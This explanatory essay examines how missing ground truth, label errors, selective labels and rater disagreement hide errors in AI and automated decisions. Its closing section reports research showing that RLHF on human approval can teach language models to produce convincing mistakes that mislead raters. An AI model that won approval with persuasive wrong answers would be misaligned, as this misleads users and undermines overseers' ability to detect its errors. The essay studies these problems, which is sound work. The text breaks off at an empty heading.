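# How missing ground truth hides errors in AI outputs and shapes trust and reliance

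## Ground truth, trust and reliance: what the words mean

People ask AI systems many questions whose answers they cannot check, or can check only late or with difficulty. Suppose a freelance designer wants to take on a new client, but an old contract forbids her to work for competitors. She asks an AI assistant whether that clause is enforceable. The assistant replies, in a few clear paragraphs, that it is not, and she signs with the new client. The answer may well be right, but if it is wrong, nothing on the screen marks the error, and she may learn of it only when the old client's lawyer writes to her. Researchers who study such situations use everyday words, especially "trust" and "reliance", in narrower senses than usual.

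*Ground truth* is the correct answer or real outcome against which someone can judge an output. For the designer, it is how a court would rule on her clause. Researchers often have the ground truth before a study begins. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked lay people to assess a computer model's verdicts on images of skin lesions, using only images whose correct label was already known. The designer has no such label. An answer can be missing because, for example, it costs too much to find or because there is no single right answer.

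*Verification* means finding out whether an output is correct using evidence other than the output itself. The designer could read the statute and recent cases, or pay a lawyer. Asking the assistant whether it is sure does not count, since its reply is also output. *Outcome feedback* means learning, after acting on an output, whether it was correct. A court judgment would give the designer outcome feedback. Silence from the old client would not, because the client might not enforce the clause even if it were enforceable.

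When the ground truth is unavailable, people often use a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. For example, a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients may have no direct measure of illness and may use medical cost instead. A system can predict cost accurately and still misjudge how ill people are, such as when someone is very ill but gets little treatment.

A language model, the kind of system behind the designer's assistant, builds an answer by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far, and adding one. The probabilities come from training on large amounts of text. They measure how well a word continues the passage, which is related to, but different from, whether the resulting sentence is true. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a further stage of training in which people rate or compare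 a model's outputs and developers adjust the model towards outputs that people rate highly. The ratings act as a proxy label for the quality of an answer.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

The terms for what the designer does with her answer come from research on automation in cockpits, control rooms and factories, which long predates today's chatbots. Two human-factors researchers, Lee and See (2004), give the fullest account in their review *Trust in automation*. They credit the engineer Thomas Sheridan with suggesting in 1975 that trust might shape how people deal with machines as it shapes how they deal with one another. An earlier review by Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already named the ways the use of automation goes wrong. *Misuse* means relying on automation too much, and *disuse* means neglecting it, which commonly happens after too many false alarms. *Abuse*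 means that designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it.

Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

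Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of putting oneself at risk. Lee and See defined *trust* as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Because the definition includes vulnerability, it fits the designer, who could face a lawsuit, better than someone who asks an assistant for a synonym and has little at stake. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on an output, whatever one feels about the system that produced it.

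To distinguish trust from reliance, Lee and See borrowed a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The designer believes that the assistant answered her earlier questions about invoices well. This belief leads to a general expectation that it will serve her well, which is trust. She then decides to follow its advice on the clause, which is the intention, and signs, which is reliance.

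Trust and reliance do not always go together. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system they do not trust much. For example, Williams (2026) notes in *From Process to Evidence* that people without lawyers already use language models to analyse and draft legal documents, and that the model is often the only help they can get.

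Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, writes that the field has no agreed definition of trust. His own combines a readiness to accept vulnerability with a readiness to use the machine, which researchers can measure by what people do as well as by what they say. On that definition, the designer's signature is itself a sign of trust. But she might have signed because she had no money for a lawyer and the new client was impatient. Separating trust, as an attitude, from reliance, as a behaviour, allows for that explanation, and recent work mostly keeps them separate. For example, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, ties trust to accepting vulnerability and reliance to acting on advice.

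Legal duties concern mainly what people do with AI output, rather than how much they trust it. The New York court rules that Williams examined include a model rule, which judges may adopt, requiring anyone who files a document prepared with AI to review it carefully and make sure that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes. A lawyer who files without checking breaks such a rule even if they distrust the tool, and a lawyer who trusts it completely still complies with the part about fabricated sources if they check every citation.

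### Calibrated trust and automation bias

*Trustworthiness* is how well a system performs the task. Unlike trust, which belongs to the user, it is a property of the system, although Sheridan notes that some papers also use the word for a subjective judgement. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches trustworthiness on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. More trust is therefore not necessarily better. A questionnaire about how much people trust a system cannot show on its own whether their trust is calibrated, because that also requires measuring the system's performance.

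Lee and See use two further terms to describe how finely trust follows performance. *Resolution* is low when large differences in what a system can do produce only small differences in trust. *Specificity* has two forms. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts particular functions to different degrees, and temporal specificity is high when trust follows changes in performance from moment to moment. The assistant may be excellent at putting the clause into plain English and poor at the case law of the designer's state. If she trusts it equally for both because it did well with her invoices, her trust has low functional specificity. Her trust could then match the assistant's average performance but be too high for the question that matters. Williams observes that lawyers' duty to verify in proportion to the task and the tool presupposes that they know how well the tool performs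 each task.

*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong outputs. *Automation bias* is the narrower tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what the automation misses, despite evidence to the contrary. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) apply the term to AI in general and say that organisations can show the bias as well as individuals.

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied automation bias for NASA, and their distinction between two kinds of error is now standard. Skitka explains in *Automation* that people make *omission errors* when they miss a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. They make *commission errors* when they follow an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or even though other sources contradict it.

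One of her experiments illustrates the definitions. Students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched several gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone, and recommended a response. On six occasions the aid did not announce a real event, and a student who did not respond made an omission error. On six others the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and a student who followed the recommendation made a commission error. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate.

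The students in the simulator could check every recommendation by glancing at an instrument they knew to be correct. The designer instead has statutes and court decisions, which she may not know how to find or read. If she accepts a wrong answer, she has over-relied. Whether she has also shown automation bias depends on what counts as available evidence and how much work one expects of someone in her position.

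Unlike Skitka, Williams uses the words omission and commission for defects in a text. A reader can check a fabricated citation, which is a defect of commission, by looking it up. To find a missing precedent, which is an omission, the reader has to redo the research that the tool was supposed to do. Both usages apply when a lawyer overlooks a precedent because the tool left it out, since the draft has an omission and the lawyer makes an omission error in Skitka's sense.

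### The two rates of appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting outputs that are wrong. This definition is common but not universal, and Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes the term as not well defined in the literature. Measuring appropriate reliance takes two rates, which *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) plots on separate axes: the probability of following the AI when it is correct and the probability of overriding it when it is incorrect. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that people recognise as wrong. It equals the share of wrong outputs they reject, as long as they reject an output only when they think it is wrong.

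Suppose a user receives 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and accepts 76 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All outputs | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Someone with an answer key can fill in the whole table. The user accepted 76 of the 80 right outputs (95%) and rejected 5 of the 20 wrong ones (25%). The 15 wrong outputs that the user accepted are over-reliance, and the 4 right ones that the user rejected are *under-reliance*. The key also shows that the review achieved little. The user made 81 correct decisions out of 100, and would have made 80 by accepting everything. Of the 91 outputs the user accepted, 15 were wrong, or about 16%, compared with 20% of outputs before review.

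Without the key, only the bottom row is left, which shows that the user accepted 91 of 100 outputs. An observer who also knew that 20 outputs were wrong, but not which ones, could only place the detection rate between zero, if all nine rejected outputs were right, and 45%, if all nine were wrong. An observer who did not know the number of errors could say nothing about the detection rate. A user who judged every output correctly, accepting 91 right outputs and rejecting 9 wrong ones, would leave the same record as one who judged every output incorrectly, accepting 91 wrong outputs and rejecting 9 right ones. Raees and Papangelis make the general point that what they call the agreement fraction, the share of cases in which users agree with the AI, does not capture whether their reliance was appropriate.

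Neither rate is informative alone. A user who accepts every output scores 100% on the right ones but catches no errors. Rejecting every output catches all the errors, but the user then gets no use from the system. If users become more willing to accept outputs in general, they accept more right ones and catch fewer errors, even if they are no better at telling right from wrong. When most outputs are right, this also tends to raise the total number of correct decisions, so a score that counts only correct decisions can reward people for accepting outputs without checking them.

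Some of the 76 right outputs may have matched what the user already thought. Even with a complete answer key, accepting those is little evidence that the user can judge the system. Many experiments therefore ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures, introduced in 2023, that count only cases in which a person switched from a wrong answer to correct advice or kept a right answer despite incorrect advice.

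The table also assumes that every output is wholly right or wholly wrong. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu observe in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, that most studies make this assumption and that most also assume ground truth exists. Both assumptions can easily be false for an assistant's reply about a contract. The assistant might be right that a clause is too broad but wrong that a court would therefore strike it out entirely, when the court might only narrow it.

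Fok and Weld proposed a different standard, which Passi and colleagues favour for generative AI. Fok and Weld call the usual definition outcome-graded, because whether reliance was appropriate depends on whether the output turned out to be right. Under a strategy-graded definition, reliance is appropriate if the person could expect the system to do better than they would alone. In their example, a human is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure and follows the AI has acted sensibly even in the rare case where it is wrong, yet that case counts as inappropriate under the outcome-graded definition. The objection is fair if the aim is to judge the person, but the outcome-graded count is the one to use for finding out how many errors get through. "Over-reliance" then means that someone accepted a wrong output, without implying that they were careless. The strategy-graded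 standard also needs ground truth, since somebody has to have checked the AI's answers to arrive at the figure of 99.999%.

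## How a correct answer can be missing, and how evaluation then misses errors

People judging an AI system's output may lack the ground truth for four reasons: they cannot check an answer that exists, the answer comes late, their own decision prevents anyone from observing it, or there is no agreed answer.

### Four kinds of missing answer

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied how readers check statistics in articles. One of its examples is a public health report's statement that people with two COVID-19 vaccinations had a lower risk of dying with the disease than people with one or none. Anyone with the dataset and some skill can test the statement by comparing the right groups, but a reader without the time or the tools cannot. The correct answer is missing only for that reader, so a researcher with the data can still measure how often such statements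 are wrong.

An evaluation that relies on readers to notice errors will underestimate the error rate if they miss some. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and its users recognise only 50 of the errors and report all 50. Going by those reports alone, the developer would estimate the error rate at 5% instead of 20%.

In breast cancer screening, the correct answer comes late. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) quotes a hospital manager who said that it takes at least a year to find out whether a "clear" result was wrong. An evaluation that stops sooner counts missed cancers as correct answers. Suppose a tool declares 1,000 mammograms clear, and ten of the women have cancer. If three of the cancers are found within three months and the other seven later, the tool's error rate among these women appears to be about 0.3% at three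 months, when it is actually 1%. False alarms tend to surface faster, because doctors often send a woman with a suspicious mammogram for a biopsy. An early evaluation can therefore make a cautious tool look worse than one that misses cancers.

Sometimes waiting does not help, because the decision itself prevents the event that would reveal the correct answer. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial, for example, never learns whether that person would have come back to court if released.

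Finally, there may be no agreed answer. Radiologists have several accepted methods for outlining a brain tumour on a scan, and these give different results. Experts can also disagree about a fact, such as whether a shadow on a chest X-ray is pneumonia, which a further scan may settle. Other disagreements, such as whether a remark is offensive, are matters of judgement that no test can settle.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a related distinction between information that is missing from a question and information that has no fixed value. It defines a task's *reliability ceiling* as R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the correct output Y before seeing the input X, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. The ceiling is 1 for arithmetic and formal proofs. For medical diagnosis it is below 1, but more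 tests can raise it. For creative writing and open-ended advice, it stays below 1 no matter what is added to the input, because correctness depends partly on the reader.

For example, if the freelance designer does not tell her assistant which state she lives in, and half of the states enforce clauses like hers, her question may give no indication of the correct answer. Naming the state could determine it. But Majumdar's ceiling concerns what the input determines, not whether the user can check the result. A long proof has a ceiling of 1 even for a reader who cannot follow it.

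The designer's question can be hard to check for all four reasons. She may be unable to read the case law, and a court ruling would come months or years after she signs. If she turns the new client down, no court will rule. Lawyers may also differ over whether the restriction in her contract is reasonable.

### Errors in the reference labels

Evaluators usually measure a model's accuracy by comparing its outputs with *reference labels*, the answers on record for a set of test cases. According to the consensus recommendations *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, labels in medicine may be experts' judgements, measurements such as a blood test for a heart attack, or proxies such as the cost of care, and every type can be biased.

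The effect of wrong labels is easiest to work out for a yes/no task. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. Assume that the errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to be wrong where the label is wrong than anywhere else. The model agrees with the label when both are right, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*). It also agrees when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)*e*, because a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. The measured accuracy is therefore

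*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If a model is 95% accurate and 10% of the labels are wrong, the model's answers match the labels in 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%, of cases. In 1,000 test cases, the model's answers and the labels would compare as follows.

| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Model wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The evaluator counts all 140 disagreements as model errors, although the model was right in 95 of them. The evaluator also misses five real errors, in cases where the label is wrong too.

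Rewriting the same formula as *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*) shows that label errors shrink the differences between models. With 10% of labels wrong, models that are 95% and 90% accurate score 86% and 82%. A perfect model scores 90%, which is the highest expected score for any model whose errors are independent of the label errors.

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, a model that matches every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100% although its true accuracy is 90%. A perfect model scores only 90%. Copying the labels' mistakes is a real danger when the same people, or people with the same training, label both the training data and the test data. If radiologists regularly mistake one kind of harmless shadow for a tumour, a model can learn the same mistake from their labels. It is much less likely to learn errors caused by lapses of attention, because they follow no pattern.

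Most models probably fall between independence and copying. If *s* is the share of cases in which model and label are both wrong, the measured accuracy on a yes/no task is *a* − *e* + 2*s*. A score of 86% could come from the 95% accurate model in the table or from an 86% accurate model that repeats half of the labels' mistakes. An evaluator who knew *e*, and knew that the errors were independent, could calculate the true accuracy from the score. Learning either of these requires ground truth for at least some cases.

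Label errors may also be more common for some groups of people than for others. If 5% of the labels are wrong for one group of patients and 20% for another, a model that is 95% accurate for both groups scores 90.5% on the first and 77% on the second, so it appears to serve the second group badly. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes label biases as impossible to observe in purely observational data, since a difference between groups could be real or come from biased labels. Telling the two apart may take a dedicated study.

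Managers at a large US hospital met these problems when they considered adopting AI tools for radiology. Lebovitz and colleagues followed 23 of them, all physicians or medically trained AI specialists, for 11 months in 2019, sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and interviewed managers as their opinions changed. The managers looked closely at five tools, whose developers reported accuracy mainly as AUC, the area under a curve that plots a tool's hits against its false alarms. An AUC of 1.0 means that the tool ranks every diseased case above every healthy one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The high reported scores included 0.989 for a tool that assesses bone age from X-rays of children's hands and 0.93 for a mammogram tool, 0.11 higher than the score of the radiologists it was compared with.

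The hospital then ran its own pilot studies, and all five tools performed disappointingly. To understand why, the managers examined the labels. The developers of the bone age, brain tumour and chest X-ray tools had used the readings of a few experts as ground truth. The managers knew how much such readings vary, and one said of the field, "There's no gold standard." Lebovitz and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic errors affect 10 to 20% of cases, so the 10% in the worked example is plausible.

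The developers of the two breast cancer tools had firmer evidence. They used biopsies for the mammogram tool, and biopsies or a diagnosis after one year of follow-up for the ultrasound tool. But the managers found a different weakness in the mammogram study, because its radiologists had looked only at the current image to keep the comparison with the tool even. In practice, radiologists also look at a patient's earlier images, and failing to do so counts as malpractice. A tool that outperforms radiologists who lack those images may not outperform radiologists who have them.

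The pilots do not prove that the tools were bad, either. The hospital scored them against the opinions of one or two of its own radiologists. For most of the breast cancer cases it used a single radiologist's reading, which is weaker evidence than the developers had used. A low score could mean that the tool was wrong, that the hospital's label was wrong, or that both readings were defensible. But some failures were obvious, such as when the brain tumour tool marked part of the scalp as tumour.

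The hospital moved forward with the bone age, brain tumour and chest tools and left the future of the two breast cancer tools open. The first three were the ones whose developers had relied on expert opinion alone. The managers had other reasons for going ahead, such as hoping to reach urgent patients sooner. One manager thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost any tool would improve on it.

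### Outcomes that a decision hides

Labels can all be correct and still give a false error rate if they cover the wrong cases. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, call data *selectively labelled* when earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe. Their main example is bail. Judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail or release a defendant, and each decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*). That prediction can be checked only for defendants who are released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and social media moderation.

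For example, a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of the 600 default. It refuses the other 400, of whom 300 would have repaid.

| | Repays, or would have | Defaults, or would have | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Refused | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The lender sees 30 defaults among 600 loans, an error rate of 5%. It also refused 300 people who would have repaid, but its accounts don't record those mistakes. In total, it was wrong about 330 of the 1,000 applicants, or 33%.

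The visible error rate can fall even as decisions get worse. If the lender approves only its 300 safest applicants and five of them default, it sees an error rate of 1.7%. But it now refuses 575 people who would have repaid, so its true error rate is 58%.

The lender might not mind, since a default may cost it much more than a lost customer. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the two mistakes mainly hurt different people. Defaults hurt the lender, which can observe them, while wrongful refusals hurt applicants and can't be observed by anyone. A lender that tracks only its default rate is therefore tracking its own losses and not the harm to applicants.

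Selective labels also make it hard to test a new model on old decisions. D'Amour advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans and had records of its human loan officers' decisions. If an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right. But if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. The company could therefore measure what it would gain from a stricter model, but not from a more lenient one.

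A lender can measure the distortion by lending to some applicants at random. The lender Monedo did this, and Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used the randomly approved loans as ground truth in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. They found that when they tested a credit model only on applicants accepted in the ordinary way, their estimate of its AUC was off by about 0.12, compared with a true value of about 0.80. Their estimate of the share of bad loans among applicants the model would accept was typically off by 3.6 percentage points, compared with a true share of about 24%.

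Kozodoi and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the distortion was much larger. Testing on accepted applicants suggested that 1.4% of the model's loans would go bad, but the true figure was 21%. They assumed that only 30% of applicants were good risks and found that the gap widens as a lender accepts fewer people, so the simulated figure is weak evidence about a lender that accepts most applicants. The Monedo result is better evidence of what happens in practice, although it comes from one company's small loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites two other studies in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of credit models for all applicants.

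Kozodoi and colleagues used one of several methods for learning about the hidden cases. They filled in the missing outcomes at random many times, using the default probabilities from an existing credit model. This reduced the error in AUC on the Monedo data to about 0.01. The method depends on those probabilities, but in the simulation even rough ones gave a better estimate than leaving out the refused applicants.

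Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called *contraction*, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80, an evaluator can take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten whom the model rates as most dangerous. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are on record, so the evaluator can compare them with the outcomes of the strict judge's 80. The comparison is fair if the two judges see similar defendants. It leaves out the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed, and whom the model might have rated as safe to release.

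Even when nothing is known about such cases, an evaluator can calculate how much they could change the result. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that gives the limits of this effect. Suppose a new model would approve 100 of the 400 applicants whom the lender refused. If all 100 would have repaid, the model is right about them and the loan officers are wrong, and if all 100 would have defaulted, the reverse is true. These 100 people are a tenth of all applicants, so the difference between the model's error rate and the loan officers' could lie anywhere in a range 20 percentage points wide. More data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

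A randomised trial can do better if it compares loan officers who have AI help with loan officers who do not. The total number of errors in each group is the number of approved defaulters plus the number of refused people who would have repaid. With some rearrangement, this equals

2 × (approved defaulters) + (all refused) − (all who would default).

The lender can count everything in this formula except the last term. Because it assigns applicants to the groups at random, that term should be about the same in both groups, and it cancels when the lender subtracts one total from the other. If the officers without help produce the table above, their total is 460 minus the unknown number. If officers with AI help approve 650 of another 1,000 applicants and 40 default, their total is 430 minus about the same number. AI help has then prevented about 30 errors, although the visible default rate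 has risen from 5% to 6.2%. This assumes that an applicant's repayment depends on getting the loan and not on how the officer reached the decision. The comparison also shows only the difference between the groups, not the true error rate of either.

A model that makes decisions also determines which outcomes will be available for retraining it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this cycle. A lender publishes a model, accepts everyone who scores above a threshold, and observes outcomes only for those people. If the model wrongly scores some type of applicant below the threshold, none of them gets a loan, so retraining only on accepted applicants gives the lender no direct evidence of the mistake.

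### Forecasts that make themselves true

With selective labels, the outcome is missing. The problem is harder to notice when the outcome is recorded but the prediction helped cause it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that people find credible enough to act on and that comes true because of how they act.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital uses a model to estimate patients' chance of survival and does not offer ECMO to those with less than a 10% chance. The model might put patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant below that threshold. They no longer receive a treatment that could have saved some of them, so their survival may get worse. If ECMO later improves enough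 to help such patients, the hospital will not find out while it follows this rule.

The usual measures of a model's accuracy can improve even as the model harms patients. Suppose that, with treatment, 60 of 100 patients survive in one group and 30 of 100 in a second. A model correctly predicts a lower chance of survival for the second group, and the hospital responds by treating only the first. Only five patients in the second group then survive, so 25 more die. But the AUC, which measures how well the model separates survivors from those who die, rises from 0.65 to 0.81 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

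*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) mathematically characterises a set of models whose use harms a group of patients without reducing the models' measured ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. A hospital that checks only this ability after it starts using a model could therefore keep a harmful one.

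Checking calibration would help in the example. Here, a model is *calibrated* if about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of survival do survive. The model gave the second group a 30% chance, but only 5% survived once treatment stopped, so the check would reveal the mismatch. However, stable calibration is a bad sign for a model meant to improve treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it has not changed the distribution of outcomes, and the model was useless for decisions.

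Calibration after deployment can also hide a mistake that was there from the start. Suppose the model had wrongly given the second group a 5% chance when 30% would have survived with treatment. The hospital would have withheld treatment, 5% would have survived, and the forecast would have looked right. Only records from before the change would reveal the error. Retraining can also hide a problem. If developers update the correct model on data collected after treatment stopped, it will give the second group a 5% chance, which removes the mismatch between forecast and outcomes that could have warned the hospital.

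Acting on a good forecast can also make it look wrong. If a model predicts that a patient will soon deteriorate and doctors prevent it, the patient's record shows no deterioration, and the prediction looks like a false alarm.

Even a correct forecast may reveal little about whether treatment would have worked. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which acting on the prediction changes only how the outcome comes about. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway, the prediction of death was correct. But the patient would probably have died after the withdrawal even if treatment could have saved them, so the death is hardly evidence that treatment would have failed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises this concern about AI systems that learn from the results of their own recommendations. It suggests giving less statistical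 weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and using data from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This leaves less data, and the treated patients may be unusual, since a doctor who goes against a forecast may have seen a reason for hope that is not in the records.

### Rater disagreement and AI judges

Much of what language models produce, such as summaries, advice and conversation, has no later outcome to check it against. Evaluators instead ask people to rate the outputs or, increasingly, save time and money by using another large language model (LLM), a practice called *LLM-as-a-judge*. The judge's ratings then serve as reference labels and have the same problems as any other labels. In particular, if the judge and the model under test have learned the same falsehood, the judge will tend to mark the error as correct.

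AI judges are least reliable when they rate one answer at a time without a reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and their responses. The same judge often gave the same response different scores when asked again, and the scores clustered near the top of the scale. In many pairs of responses, the judge gave the preferred response and the other one equal scores.

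Such ties can make a judge look better than it is. In the same study, judges reached agreement figures such as 92.6% when ties counted as correct, and much lower figures when they did not. A judge that gave every response the same score would reach 100% on the lenient measure without detecting any bad answers. The reference preferences came from another language model, GPT-4, so even the strict measure shows agreement with that model and not necessarily with the truth.

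Evaluators usually validate an LLM judge by comparing it with people. Several people rate each item, and the evaluator combines their ratings into one "gold" label, often by majority, then chooses the judge that agrees most often with the gold labels. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an item has more than one reasonable rating. It compares *forced choice*, in which a rater must pick one option, with *response sets*, in which a rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

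The two methods can give opposite results from the same opinions. Of 100 people judging whether a comment is toxic, 40 might think only "no" is reasonable, 20 might think only "yes" is, and 40 might accept either. If everyone must choose one answer and the 40 who accept either all choose "no", the count is 80 to 20 and the gold label is "not toxic". If those 40 all choose "yes", the count is 60 to 40 and the gold label is "toxic". With response sets, the evaluator would see that 60 people find "toxic" reasonable and 80 find "not toxic" reasonable, which the single label does not show.

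Guerdan and colleagues express this as an equation, *O* = *F*(*E*θ*), where θ* is the distribution of response sets that careful raters would give, *E* accounts for raters' errors, and *F* describes how they pick one option when they consider several reasonable. Most evaluations record only *O*, the forced-choice ratings. If people and an AI judge find the same options reasonable but choose among them differently, *F* differs between them, and the judge scores lower for disagreements that are not about the content. Another judge may score higher because it happens to pick as people do.

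In one experiment, five commercial language models acted as judges, rating the toxicity of comments from a public dataset. The judge that ranked first under the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for more than one reasonable rating per comment. This figure comes from one task and five judges, and the gap could be smaller where most items have a clear answer. Still, a developer who uses the wrong judge can filter a model's outputs incorrectly or misestimate how many are toxic, even when the judge's validation score looks good.

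An easy partial fix is to let raters mark more than one option, or to add a "maybe" option and tell them when to use it. This better records what people find acceptable, which is the right standard for questions of taste or tone. It helps less with questions of fact that the raters cannot check. If most raters find a false statement about contract law reasonable, a judge that accepts it will match their ratings, and the error will count as a correct answer.

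## How training on approval leaves errors that people miss

Developers use people's ratings to evaluate models and to train them. If raters accept a false statement about contract law, training on their ratings makes the model more likely to produce similar statements.

### From ratings to updates

RLHF depends on people's ratings, but rating every answer produced in training would take too long, so developers usually train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the ratings. The reward model scores the language model's new answers, and an algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

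*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The oracle reward, R*, measures what developers want, such as a correct answer. The human reward is the rating a person gives, often in a hurry. The training reward is the reward model's estimate of that rating, and developers use only this estimate to update the language model. If hurried raters overlook some type of error, the reward model learns to score answers containing it highly, and the update makes the error more common.

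In a standard mathematical model of the update, an answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward, and then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls β optimisation pressure. With a larger β, training moves the model further towards high-reward answers.

Suppose a model answers the same legal question 100 times. It is right 40 times, makes an obvious mistake 40 times and makes a convincing mistake 20 times. Raters approve 90% of the right answers and 10% of the obvious mistakes. They also approve 90% of the convincing mistakes, because they cannot tell them from right answers. If β is large enough to raise the odds of a well-rated answer over an obvious mistake sixfold, the results change as follows.

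| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 | 60 |
| Obvious mistakes | 40 | 10 |
| Convincing mistakes | 20 | 30 |
| Answers that raters approve | 58 | 82 |

The training raises accuracy from 40% to 60%. But it also makes convincing mistakes more common, because they earn the same reward as right answers. However long the training continues, there will be one convincing mistake for every two right answers.

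The outcome is worse if the model cannot find the right answer. Suppose it starts with 80 obvious mistakes and 20 convincing ones. The same update leaves 40 obvious mistakes and 60 convincing ones. Approval rises from 26% to 58%, although every answer is still wrong.

Asking several people to rate each answer helps only if they make different mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias that agreement checks will not remove.

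### Two reasons why people catch fewer errors

In the first example, raters catch 38 of the 60 mistakes before training (63%) and 12 of the 40 mistakes after it (30%). Their detection rate falls because the model makes convincing mistakes more often. This is *learned persuasion*, in which training on approval makes wrong answers look more like right ones.

The detection rate can also fall without any error becoming more convincing, if training removes the obvious errors first. Suppose a model makes 15 obvious errors, of which people catch 90%, and 5 subtle ones, of which they catch 30%. A better version makes 3 obvious errors and 4 subtle ones, and people still catch the same share of each kind. The table compares this with a case of learned persuasion in which all 20 errors remain and the detection rate falls by the same amount.

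| | Errors | Caught | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| After training, mostly subtle errors left over | 7 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 56% |
| After training, same errors made more persuasive | 20 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 56% |

A detection rate of 56% is therefore possible whether a model exposes its users to fewer hidden errors or many more. Telling the two cases apart requires counting the errors or comparing how often people catch the same error before and after training.

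With the better version, the number of errors that people notice falls by about three quarters, from 15 to 3.9, but the number they miss falls by only 38%. Someone who judges the model by the errors they notice will think it has improved more than it has.

### Wrong answers to the same questions

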